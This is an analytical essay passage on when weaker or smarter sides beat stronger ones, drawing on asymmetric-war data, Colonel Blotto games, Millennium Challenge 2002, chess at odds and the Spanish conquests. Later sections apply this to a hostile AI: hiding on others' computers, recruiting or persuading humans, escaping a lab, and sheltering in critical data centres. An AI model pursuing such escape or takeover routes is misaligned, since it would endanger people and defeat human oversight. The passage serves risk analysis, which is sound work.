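Laboratory biology is slower. Chai's antibody work took just under two weeks from design to laboratory result, which biologists would consider fast. Testing a drug on people takes far longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and named its candidate in February 2021, after about 18 months of work. In June 2025, it published the results of its first trial of whether the drug helps patients. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest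 dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works.

Treating each patient in the trial took only 12 weeks of those four years. Much of the rest went to earlier safety tests, getting permissions and finding patients. A side that ignored the rules could skip some of these steps, but it would know less about what its drug did and would risk being noticed.

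Organisations are slower still, because the people in them have to live with a change before anyone can tell whether it works. In a trial published in 2025, 141 organisations in six countries tried a four-day week for six months. Employees reported less burnout and higher job satisfaction. But the organisations had volunteered, so even after six months the results couldn't show whether a four-day week would suit companies that hadn't volunteered.

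Someone who can run a test in one minute can run about 525,000 in a year, learning from each before starting the next. Two-week laboratory rounds allow 26 a year, and six-month trials in organisations allow two. Running many tests at once helps, as it did for Chai, but doesn't make each round shorter. These waits are a second reason, besides chaos, to expect the smarter side to have a larger lead in writing software than in running an alliance or training an army. An action that needs both kinds of work can go no faster than the slower one.

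### Limits that apply to everyone

Some limits would hold however intelligent an agent became. It can't get more energy out of a machine than goes in. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can convert at most half the heat it absorbs into work. No signal can cross the 5,600 kilometres between London and New York in less than about 19 milliseconds. These limits let a forecaster rule out whole classes of plans without having to imagine each one.

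Limits on computation also restrict how far a mind can replace experiments with simulations. The equations that govern electrons are well known but very hard to solve exactly. A single unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If a program divides space into ten points in each direction and stores a number for every possible arrangement of those electrons, it needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, but even a very accurate and computationally demanding one has missed a basic electrical property of diamond by 8%. A smarter mind would probably find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

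People have built nothing close to many of the known physical limits. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes a 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or a similar crystal. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and this design may not work, but the calculation suggests that evolved cells fall well short of what physics allows.

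The same is true of how fast a side can build up its strength. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007, a rate that doubles production in a little over five years. The article argues that economics sets no ceiling on growth, because future machines may be much better at making other machines. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size in weeks. Algae, which are solar-powered and copy themselves, can double in less than a day.

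A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. That is about 52 years at China's rate, 40 weeks if each doubling takes four weeks, and ten days if each takes one day. This growth needs sunlight and raw materials, so it has to slow down eventually, but a conflict could be over long before then. The shorter times assume that somebody already has a self-copying machine. They don't include the time needed to invent it, or the chance that someone notices and stops the work.

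## How materially weaker sides have won by changing the contest

A side with few resources can sometimes win without acquiring more by moving the fight to a place, or changing to a way of fighting, where its opponent's resources count for less. In their 1974 title fight, Muhammad Ali leaned on the ropes and let George Foreman, who hit much harder, wear himself out. Ali knocked him out in the eighth round.

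### Two centuries of lopsided wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, uses that fight to introduce a study of wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He took his cases mainly from a standard catalogue of wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. To measure strength, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's score, because powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's.

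In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. After halving, the ratio is about 50 to 1. The threshold of five is less extreme than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by troops. A country with 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent passes it.

His list contains 197 wars, one of them with no recorded outcome. In 57 of the other 196, or 29%, the stronger side failed to win. Grouped by the year they began, they show a clear trend:

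| Wars beginning in | Number of wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–49 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–98 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates as failures for the stronger side, so the last row includes the Korean War. Toft (2017) writes that strong sides have lost most of these wars since 1950, but some of those losses were draws.

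The measure also leaves out wealth, weapons and training. Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 appear in the list as failures by the stronger side, and so does Israel's victory in 1967. The winners had fewer people but better-organised forces. These wars are evidence that skill can beat numbers, but the winners fought conventionally and didn't need to change the contest.

### Fighting the same way or differently

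Arreguín-Toft divides strategies into *direct* and *indirect*. A direct strategy targets the enemy's ability to fight, for instance by destroying its army or taking its capital. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to continue. For a weak side this means guerrilla war, in which small groups avoid pitched battles and slowly add to the enemy's losses for as long as it stays. For a strong side it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians or putting them in camps.

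When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63% of the time, or 14 wars out of 22. Ivan Arreguín-Toft thinks this is because wars between opposite strategies lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7 years for the others. A government that expected to crush a tiny opponent has to explain each year of delay to its public or to rival politicians, who may eventually force it to stop.

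In Vietnam, American units won nearly all the large battles, so the North put more of its effort into guerrilla war. The Americans responded with a programme to kill guerrilla leaders, which badly damaged the guerrilla forces. In Arreguín-Toft's view, the United States had beaten the North militarily by 1969. But the North was still refusing American terms when the American public turned against the war.

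The Vietnamese guerrillas relied on methods their enemy already knew. Mao Zedong had published his methods decades earlier, and rebels in Algeria, Cuba and Malaya copied them. The guerrillas' opponents knew about this kind of war but couldn't find a way to defeat it without great sacrifice. In the matching-pennies game, Row's secret move lost part of its value when Column learned of it, but a move keeps its full value even when the opponent knows about it if the best reply would require too much sacrifice to use.

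Even so, knowing the strategies adds little to a forecast. Predicting a win for the stronger side in every war with a known outcome and known strategies would have been right 71% of the time. Switching to the weaker side whenever the two sides used opposite strategies would have raised that to 75%. The improvement is small because only 22 of the 169 wars involved opposite strategies. A forecaster also has to guess the strategies before the war, whereas Arreguín-Toft could read about them afterwards.

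### Problems with the coding, and other explanations

One of his definitions partly depends on the outcome the theory is meant to predict. He counts a bombing campaign that harms civilians as barbarism if it continues after damage reports have cast serious doubt on whether it works. Barbarism and conventional defence are opposite strategies in his theory, so the stronger side should lose when it uses one against the other. A bombing campaign can therefore be placed in the category where the theory predicts a loss partly because it was failing.

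He also reduces each war to a single pair of strategies, using the last pair if the sides changed strategy partway through. The Boer War of 1899–1902 ended with Boer guerrillas facing British concentration camps, so it counts as a war between similar strategies. For Vietnam, where several kinds of fighting went on at once, he writes that he coded the strategies as opposite, but his list has them as the same. He records no strategy for another 27 wars.

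Souva (2007), reviewing the later book-length study in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that armies don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all influence the choice, and they may also affect the result directly. Mountains, for example, make guerrilla war more attractive, but they also slow even an invader who faces ordinary troops. Souva also notes that the book doesn't report how often guerrilla campaigns fail.

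An older explanation, which Andrew Mack proposed in 1975, is political will. He argued that a strong country cares less about a small war because its survival isn't at stake, while the weak side's is. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong countries often behave as if everything depends on a distant war. Britain fought the Boers partly because it believed that losing the Cape would endanger India, and with it the empire. He accepts that weak political will can end a war, but only after the war has lasted longer than expected and opposition to it has had time to grow.

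Weak sides may also win because outsiders help them. Arreguín-Toft found that even weak sides without outside support were three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were opposite as when they were the same. Souva thinks this does not fully settle the question, because a weak side can buy modern weapons without any government's support, and nobody has measured how many weapons each weak side bought or how good they were. *How the Strong Lose Wars*, which studies wars between 1990 and 2008, offers another explanation based on whether the stronger side's goals were transformative.

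Mismatched strategies can't explain most of the trend. Wars with mismatched strategies rose from 6% of the total in the first half-century to 22% in the last. If the odds for each type of war had stayed constant, that would have raised the weaker side's success rate from about 26% to 33%. It actually rose from 13% to 52%. The weaker side also did better in wars where both sides used the same kind of strategy, succeeding in 2 of 30 in the first period and 12 of 30 in the last. The end of European empires, the spread of modern weapons and a declining willingness to accept the losses and expense of conquest are all plausible causes of the rest of the increase.

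### More places to fight

The Colonel Blotto game shows how much a weaker side can gain by spreading a fight over more places. In the game, which *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) traces to Émile Borel, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and a player's score is the share of battlefields won. The players are equally smart, so the game isolates the effect of material strength.

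Suppose the weaker player has one unit of force and the stronger has two. With two battlefields, the stronger player can send one unit to each. The weaker player can then at best tie on one battlefield, and wins nothing if ties go to the stronger player.

With three battlefields, the weaker player should pick two at random and divide its one unit randomly between them. The stronger player should send one of its two units to a random battlefield and divide the other randomly between the remaining two. The weaker player then wins an average of two-thirds of a battlefield, or 22% of the total, and neither player can do better by changing plans.

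A player with half the opponent's forces wins 25% of the battlefields when there are four, and the share stays at 25% when there are more. The weaker player's best strategy is to abandon half of the battlefields on average and match the opponent's average force on the rest, winning half of those. Brian Roberson's 2006 solution covers every ratio of forces for three or more battlefields. With enough battlefields, the weaker player's share is half the ratio of its forces to the opponent's, so a side with a tenth of its opponent's strength wins 5%. In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) corrected the point at which one of his formulas replaces another. For a side with half the forces, that point is four battlefields, where both formulas give 25%.

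Whether taking a quarter of the battlefields helps the weaker player depends on what counts as winning. In the game with three battlefields, the stronger player's plan never lets the weaker one take two, so the weaker player has no chance if victory goes to whoever holds the most. But if one battlefield is enough, as it might be for a smuggler or a bomber who has to get through only once, the weaker player succeeds two times in three.

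Intelligence enters the game if one player can predict what the other will do. The table gives the share of battlefields won by a player with half the opponent's forces when there are a great many of them:

| Who can foresee the other's orders | Weaker player's share |
|---|---|
| The stronger player | 0% |
| Neither | 25% |
| The weaker player, and the stronger one knows it | about 50% |
| The weaker player, and the stronger one doesn't know it | about 71% |

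In the first row, the stronger player can match every move with half of its force. In the third, the stronger player can do no better than spread its force evenly, and the weaker player then takes almost half of the battlefields by sending slightly more to each of them. In the last row, the stronger player still varies its forces at random, and the weaker player takes the most lightly defended battlefields. Good prediction can therefore nearly triple what a weak side wins, but it helps a strong side just as much.

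This assumes that both players know every battlefield. In an open contest, one side may find a battlefield that its opponent never thought to defend, and can win it with very little force.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military tested its plans for future wars in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It combined computer simulation with live forces and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The scenario was set in 2007. "Blue" played an American force, and "Red", led by retired Marine Corps general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile commander in the Gulf. Van Riper's complaints about the exercise appear in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024.

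Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming whatever he did, so he struck first, with aircraft, ships and missiles together. Because he knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience examined the missile hits and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. The umpires ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the umpires had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed to continue. One mistake in the simulation had helped Red by preventing Blue's defences from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. When the officer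 removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by one cruiser.

Restrictions on Red had begun before the attack. Red could not start major attacks at night, and the organisers refused to let it hinder Blue's ships and aircraft on their way to the region. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's staff directly, bypassing Van Riper. The staff switched on air-defence radars so Blue could destroy them. The director also forbade Van Riper to use nerve gas. Later the organisers scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue didn't have the forces to take. Blue's intelligence couldn't find the commander Van Riper was playing, so the script revealed the commander's location until his planned death on 9 August.

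The organisers had practical reasons for much of this. Real troops and aircraft were taking part on a fixed schedule, there weren't enough staff to run the simulation fully at night, and Blue still had other operations to practise. Putting sunk ships back into a training exercise is sensible if the alternative is sending thousands of people home, but it makes the final result unreliable as a test. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its ideas so far, though the organisers later acknowledged that they had scripted the end so that Blue would win.

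One run of an honest war game can still reveal a weakness, but it can't show how often that weakness would matter. Blue's losses depended on how many incoming missiles the simulation allowed it to stop, and nobody ran the attack many times with different assumptions. Van Riper's report may also be biased, because the umpires had taken away his victory, but the orders he reproduces support much of what he claims.

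Blue lost largely because people misjudged information they already had. An intelligence summary dated 15 July, which Van Riper quotes, had noted signs that Red was training to hit an important American ship with missiles from the air and the surface almost simultaneously. Blue's database described how Van Riper communicated, yet the exercise staff assumed that he would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed his other networks. The materially stronger side can correct this kind of error more easily than a failure of imagination, because it already has the information.

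### Skill against a queen

It is hard to tell how much of a victory in war came from skill, but easier in chess at odds, where one side starts with fewer pieces. Besides the games with an extra rook described earlier, titotal played games in which Stockfish started without other pieces. Players conventionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full set without the king is worth 39.

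| Removed from Stockfish | Stockfish's points | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 36 | lost every game |
| A rook | 34 | 2% |
| Two bishops | 33 | 50% |
| A queen | 30 | 90% |

These samples are small, with ten games at queen odds and only a few at knight odds, but they show how much extra material can change the result. By titotal's estimate, the chance of beating Stockfish on equal terms was less than one in a million, and an extra queen raised it to nine in ten.

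titotal won by exchanging pieces. If both players lose all their bishops and knights, 39 points against 30 becomes 27 against 18, so the lead grows from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also leave fewer pieces with which Stockfish can set traps. Guerrillas try to spread a war out, but titotal, who had more material and less skill, did best by making the game smaller and simpler.

Extra material helps only a player who knows how to use it. As a child, titotal usually lost at chess even to a father who played without a queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 600 rating points between him and his students, but perhaps only 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who are likely to blunder a piece anyway. A grandmaster given an extra knight has scored 80% against the engine Komodo, whereas titotal found the same odds hopeless against another engine, Stockfish.

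Nobody knows what advantage in a conflict with an advanced AI would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. titotal thinks it would take far more than having 30% more people, since generals have often beaten much larger armies. Stockfish also doesn't exploit its opponent's weaknesses, whereas Leela Queen Odds does. The Stockfish experiment shows that some handicaps are too large for great skill to overcome in a closed contest. In an open contest, the smarter side can look for new resources or try to persuade its opponent's people to switch sides, neither of which Stockfish can do.

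### Which side an AI would be on

An AI that turned against people would probably start out as the materially weaker side. It would have no army, and it would depend on people for electricity and computers. titotal imagines people discovering such an AI early, with every army in the world against it. People sometimes cite David's defeat of Goliath as a reason for hope against a superintelligence, but in this scenario humanity is the materially stronger side, so past victories by weaker sides are evidence for the AI's chances as much as for humanity's.

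Arreguín-Toft says guerrilla war needs a refuge and a population willing to help. An AI could seek refuge on computers without their owners' knowledge, and try to pay or persuade people to help it. Like guerrillas, it would gain by avoiding open battle until it was ready. One of titotal's readers objected to the chess comparison because a malevolent AI would not announce itself when it was weakest. The objection is fair, but an AI in hiding couldn't gather resources openly, and anyone who searched its computers might find it.

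If the AI needed only to copy itself out of one laboratory once, it would be like a Blotto player who needs to win only one battlefield, and people would have to guard every exit. But an escaped copy would still have to find power and computers every day afterwards. Takeover is a different contest from escape, so we can't infer much about the odds of takeover from the odds of escape.

Humans could also combine their resources with AI of their own. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might beat a much smarter rogue AI, just as an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. This depends on humans keeping their lead in resources and control of their own AI.

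Arreguín-Toft's data can't show how a weak side fares when it grows, because he left out the few wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal by the end. MIRI predicts that a superintelligence would overtake humanity economically and militarily, which would be a conflict of that kind. If that happened, humanity would become the weaker side in both intelligence and material strength, and would need something other than skill to make up the difference.

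### When the opponent can't go home

Many weak sides won because their opponents could leave without risking their own survival. The United States left Vietnam, France left Algeria and Portugal left Mozambique. Humanity could not withdraw from a war with an AI trying to destroy it, and an AI that people intended to delete would have nowhere to retreat either. When both sides are fighting to survive, being tired of the war is not a reason to stop, so one side can outlast the other only if the other runs out of something it needs.

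Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families where the enemy can reach them. When the British captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in 1900, the remaining Boer commanders were divided over whether to surrender, and faith in British decency helped persuade them to fight on. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps, and the Boers lost. In the Caucasus, Russia ended decades of guerrilla resistance by cutting down the forests of Chechnya and bringing up heavy artillery.

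An AI fighting humanity would have no voters to answer to and might ignore the laws of war. Human guerrillas could not count on the kind of political pressure that drove the French out of Algeria, after reports of torture helped turn opinion in France against the war. Whether an AI would show restraint depends on its goals. People would have few scruples about deleting copies of a hostile program, but they might hesitate to shut down the data centres running it if hospitals and banks needed the same machines. Those machines could therefore give the AI some of the protection that mountains give guerrillas.

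Even a clear victory may only postpone defeat. The Sioux succeeded against the United States in 1865–68 but lost in 1876–77. The Boers beat Britain in 1880–81 but lost the next war. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896, but Italy conquered it forty years later. In each case the stronger side came back with more force or a different plan. Ethiopia's extra decades of independence were worth having, but a people that defeated one hostile AI could also later face another.

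Some weak sides have won against opponents who couldn't leave. Fulgencio Batista's government was fighting in its own country, Cuba, when Fidel Castro's rebels overthrew it in 1959, and many of its soldiers had stopped fighting for it. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico relied heavily on local allies. titotal lists defection and betrayal among the features of real conflict that favour the more intelligent side. An AI that persuaded the people around it to change sides, or to ignore what it was doing, would not need to wait for humanity to give up.

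## What happened when one side did not know what the other could do

Between 1519 and 1533, small Spanish expeditions overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas. The people of those empires had never seen a horse, a steel sword or a gun. Writers who argue about conflict with a smarter AI use this example more than any other, and use it to support two different claims.

### Two arguments from the same conquests

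In "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people didn't know was possible. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of their book, quotes the comparison "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." An Aztec soldier in 1518 would not have heard of guns, so even a list of every weapon he knew would have left them out.

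Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues from the same events that an AI wouldn't need anything so strange. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, he disputes the view that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors, Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the early 1500s, were far weaker than the states they attacked, and their technology was better but not overwhelmingly better. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as largely diplomacy. The invader persuades some people to obey him, wins a battle with their help, and then has more people for the next battle.

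If the comparison with guns is a good one, the Aztecs lost to things they could not have imagined, whereas if Kokotajlo is right, they lost mostly to things they understood.

Neither argument directly shows what greater intelligence can do. The Spaniards had better weapons and more experience of dealing with strangers than the people they fought, but we have no reason to think they were cleverer. The conquests therefore show how much a lead in knowledge helps.

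### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses, a few small cannon and little more than a dozen handguns. His target was the empire of the Mexica, later called Aztecs, who ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan, where Mexico City now stands.

On the way inland Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded and attacked for decades. Horses and steel were new to the Tlaxcalans, but they killed two horses in one of the first clashes. After about three weeks of fighting in September 1519, they offered Cortés an alliance against the Mexica. This was ordinary in the region, where states had always sought partners against stronger neighbours, and the Spaniards were attractive partners because of their weapons.

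Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest on 8 November. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage about a week later and ruled through him for months. If so, he used a known tactic that his host did not expect. Both sides knew what a hostage was, and Spaniards had been seizing local rulers in the Caribbean since the 1490s. Taking Moctezuma hostage also broke the rules of hospitality, which he had relied on his guests to follow.

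The most famous surprise of the war, the capture of Moctezuma, may be partly invented. Some historians doubt that he was a prisoner before the spring of 1520. Cortés had a reason to exaggerate, because if the emperor had already submitted to Spain, the later war was the lawful suppression of a revolt. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the historian Matthew Restall treats such accounts as "mythistory", in which real events are reshaped for political gain.

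In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a Spanish force larger than Cortés's own. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a night attack and took over most of his men. While he was away, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Mexica chose a new ruler, Cuitláhuac, so holding Moctezuma no longer protected the Spaniards.

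The Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June 1520. The Mexica had removed the bridges from the causeways across the lake, and they attacked from canoes while the Spaniards were stuck at the gaps. Cortés reported 150 Spanish dead. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of his soldiers, put the losses over that night and the following days at more than 860. The Mexica won with ordinary methods, less than eight months after horses first entered the city.

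The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Mexica envoys came to offer the Tlaxcalans peace, and at least one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept and turn on the Spaniards. The ruling council refused and stayed with Cortés. Everyone involved could understand this decision, and it may have settled the war, since the Spaniards were in no condition to fight Tlaxcala as well.

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed Cuitláhuac after about eighty days in power, along with a large but unknown share of the population. The disease was new to Mexico, but nobody planned it, so it wasn't a move by either side.

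Cortés returned in 1521 with 13 small sailing ships, which porters had carried over the mountains in pieces. AI Impacts estimates that he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors with 400 boats. The ships and their cannon were a new kind of weapon on the lake, but they helped cut off the city's food and water, a tactic every soldier there understood. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August, after a siege of about eleven weeks.

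On those figures, at least 98% of the attackers were local people, and the two armies were roughly equal in size. Comparing 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions is accurate for the landing in 1519 but not for the battle that ended the war. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

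### Cajamarca, 1532

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback, when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and an army of perhaps 40,000 was camped nearby. He entered the town square with several thousand attendants, who carried few weapons or none, while the Spaniards hid in the buildings around it. The Spaniards fired their cannon, charged on horseback, seized Atahualpa and killed thousands of his followers in a couple of hours, without losing a man.

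In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader cites Jared Diamond's view that such a kidnapping lay outside the Incas' frame of reference, and calls this a weak form of the uncontainability that Yudkowsky illustrates with an air conditioner. Another reader replies that the Incas understood deception perfectly well.

The second reader has the better case. Earlier that year, Atahualpa's own generals had captured Huáscar. According to Spanish witnesses, Atahualpa later said he had meant to capture the Spaniards, breed their horses, and kill or castrate the men. If that report is true, each leader went into the meeting intending to seize the other. Atahualpa had thought of seizing his opponent, but he had not expected 168 men surrounded by his army to dare to do it first.

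Horses and steel made the plan feasible. Atahualpa's scouts had described both to him, and he had seen a horse gallop the day before, but neither he nor his soldiers had fought against cavalry. Because he underestimated the effect of the new equipment, a familiar plan worked and was as dangerous as one nobody could understand.

The effects lasted because the empire obeyed its ruler. Atahualpa gave orders from captivity and collected a ransom in gold and silver, and his generals did not attack while he lived. That gave the Spaniards eight months, during which about 150 more arrived. They executed him in July 1533 and marched to the capital, Cusco, helped by Huáscar's supporters and by peoples the Incas had conquered.

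### Disease, allies, steel and experience

Historians have moved away from explaining these events by any one cause. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall lists five factors, starting with epidemic disease and including divisions among native peoples and Spanish weapons. He accepts that weapons mattered, but sees the claim that they explain everything as a new version of the old belief in Spanish superiority.

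Among weapons, he ranks the long steel sword above guns and horses. The reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) agrees about the sword but finds him less convincing when he disputes that Spanish weapons in general were superior. Cajamarca supports the reviewer, since it's hard to see how 168 men could have won there on foot. Either way, guns were among the least important of the unfamiliar weapons, because Cortés had few and they were slow to reload. The comparison in "We'd Lose" would be more accurate with horses and swords in place of guns, and its point about unforeseen technology would still hold.

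The Spaniards' equipment didn't make them safe. Kokotajlo says that they were nearly wiped out several times, and that many of them gave up metal armour for the local quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

The effect of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well as Mexica, so it weakened both sides. But most Spaniards had survived it as children, and their leaders stayed alive while native leaders on both sides died. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and so led to the war between his sons, though historians disagree about which disease it was.

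Kokotajlo's third example shows that a small force could win without help from disease or weapons unknown to its opponents. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. The peoples there had lived with smallpox for centuries and already had horses, steel and guns. But the Portuguese took ports that they could supply by sea and didn't try to rule the interior, which is a much smaller achievement than conquering Mexico.

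Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors also won because of cunning that came from experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, while the Incas apparently had never heard of it. Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, but nobody ever tried giving the equipment to local warriors, and Tlaxcala had held out against the Mexica for decades without it.

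The conquests depended on allies more than on any other factor, and not all of them joined willingly. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that Cortés relied heavily on terror to win groups over. It suggests that an AI might also use terror if it needed human help, but would have no use for it if it could easily overpower people.

### Expeditions that failed

Three great successes may give a misleading impression of how often such attempts worked. Kokotajlo replies that three famous conquerors from one small region within thirty years can't be a coincidence, and that conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Several expeditions did worse than that suggests:

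| Leader and years | Place | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, 1517 | Yucatán | About 110 men | The Maya killed about half; Córdoba died of his wounds |
| Ponce de León, 1521 | Florida | About 200 | The Calusa drove them off; he died of an arrow wound |
| Ayllón, 1526 | South-eastern coast of North America | About 600 | About 150 came back |
| Narváez, 1528–36 | Florida and the Gulf coast | About 300 went inland | Four reached Mexico |
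| De Soto, 1539–43 | South-eastern North America | More than 600, with over 200 horses | About half survived; no conquest |

Hernando de Soto's expedition is the most useful case because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He took more than three times as many men to North America as Pizarro had taken to Peru, with the same kinds of weapons. He repeatedly seized chiefs as hostages, the method he had seen work in Peru, but each chief controlled only a small territory, so no single capture gave him an empire. Superior equipment and experience weren't enough without a central ruler to capture or a large body of allies to recruit.

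Hunger and disease caused many of the deaths in North America, so not all of these failures were victories for the defenders. They are still evidence against the idea that a small force with better weapons could take over wherever it landed. They also get less attention than the successes, so a reader who knows mostly the exciting stories will overestimate how often the conquistadors won. Downie, reviewing a recent history of the conquistadors, finds its pages on de Soto's "fruitless traipse" uneventful compared with the rest.

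### How quickly defenders adapted

According to one popular story, the Mexica were too awed to resist the Spaniards because they took them for gods. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), traces this story to a book published in 1552 by Cortés's former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas. Cortés was not a modest man, but the letters he wrote at the time don't mention any such belief, as The Guardian's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review* points out.

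The defenders' behaviour fits Townsend's scepticism. During the siege of 1521, according to a history that native writers compiled with a Spanish friar, Mexica warriors learned that cannonballs fly straight, so they ran in zigzags when they saw a gun. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the Spanish ships, and fixed captured swords to long poles for use against horses. At the end of June they lured the attackers into an ambush and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they later sacrificed. Many of Cortés's allies then went home for several days.

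The Incas had more time, and when they rebelled in 1536 they avoided meeting cavalry on flat ground when they could. Their general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed several Spanish relief columns by waiting until they were in narrow mountain valleys and having boulders rolled onto them. At Ollantaytambo, Inca troops flooded the plain so that the horses could hardly move. These tactics worked well against horses, but only in some places. When Quizo attacked Lima, on the coastal plain, Spanish horsemen killed him.

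Farther south, the Mapuche of Chile adapted best. Lautaro, who had looked after horses for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia as a boy, led an army that killed Valdivia in 1553. He sent his men forward in successive groups to tire the Spanish horses. The Mapuche also bred their own horses. After an uprising that began in 1598, they drove the Spaniards from their mainland towns south of the Biobío River, and they stayed independent until the 1880s.

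Inside knowledge also helped Paquiquineo, a man from what is now Virginia who spent years among the Spaniards. An article in The New York Review of Books describes how he learned the Mexica language in Mexico City and came to understand the city's political troubles. In 1570 he returned home with a group of Jesuit missionaries. A few months later, he led an attack that killed nearly all of them. The attack shows that he had learned enough about the Spaniards not to want them living near his people, but it doesn't show how his people would have fared against an army, because the missionaries had come without soldiers.

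In these cases surprise wore off within days or months, while the advantage of the weapons lasted for years. The Mexica soon learned what a horse could do, but they had no horses and no time to breed them. Surprise did the most harm in Peru, where Atahualpa was captured the first time he faced cavalry.

### Could anyone have named the winner in 1519?

Moctezuma had watchers on the coast and good reports about the newcomers, but he didn't know what they wanted or how many more would come. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* calls his position a really hard problem.

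Suppose an observer in early 1519 knew everything that anyone on either side knew, including how Spaniards had conquered the Caribbean islands, how much Tlaxcala hated the Mexica, and that smallpox had just reached Hispaniola. The observer could have seen that the Mexica were in serious danger. But a careful observer would not have been confident that Cortés himself would win, because the Maya had beaten Córdoba two years earlier and Cortés's success still depended on the arrival of Narváez's men, the timing of an epidemic and a vote in Tlaxcala.

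By May 1521 the winner was much easier to predict. The besiegers controlled the lake, the aqueduct and most of the surrounding towns, and the Mexica had few choices left. A confident prediction was not justified before the options had narrowed this much.

A forecast that Spain would win would have been safer than a forecast that Cortés would, because Spain could lose an expedition and send another. If each of five expeditions had an independent 20% chance of conquering the empire, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%. If the defenders learned enough from each attempt to halve the next one's chance, that figure would fall to 34%. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the defenders are still organized enough after the first encounters to use what they learn. The Mapuche were, but the Incas began to adapt only after they had lost their emperor and their capital.

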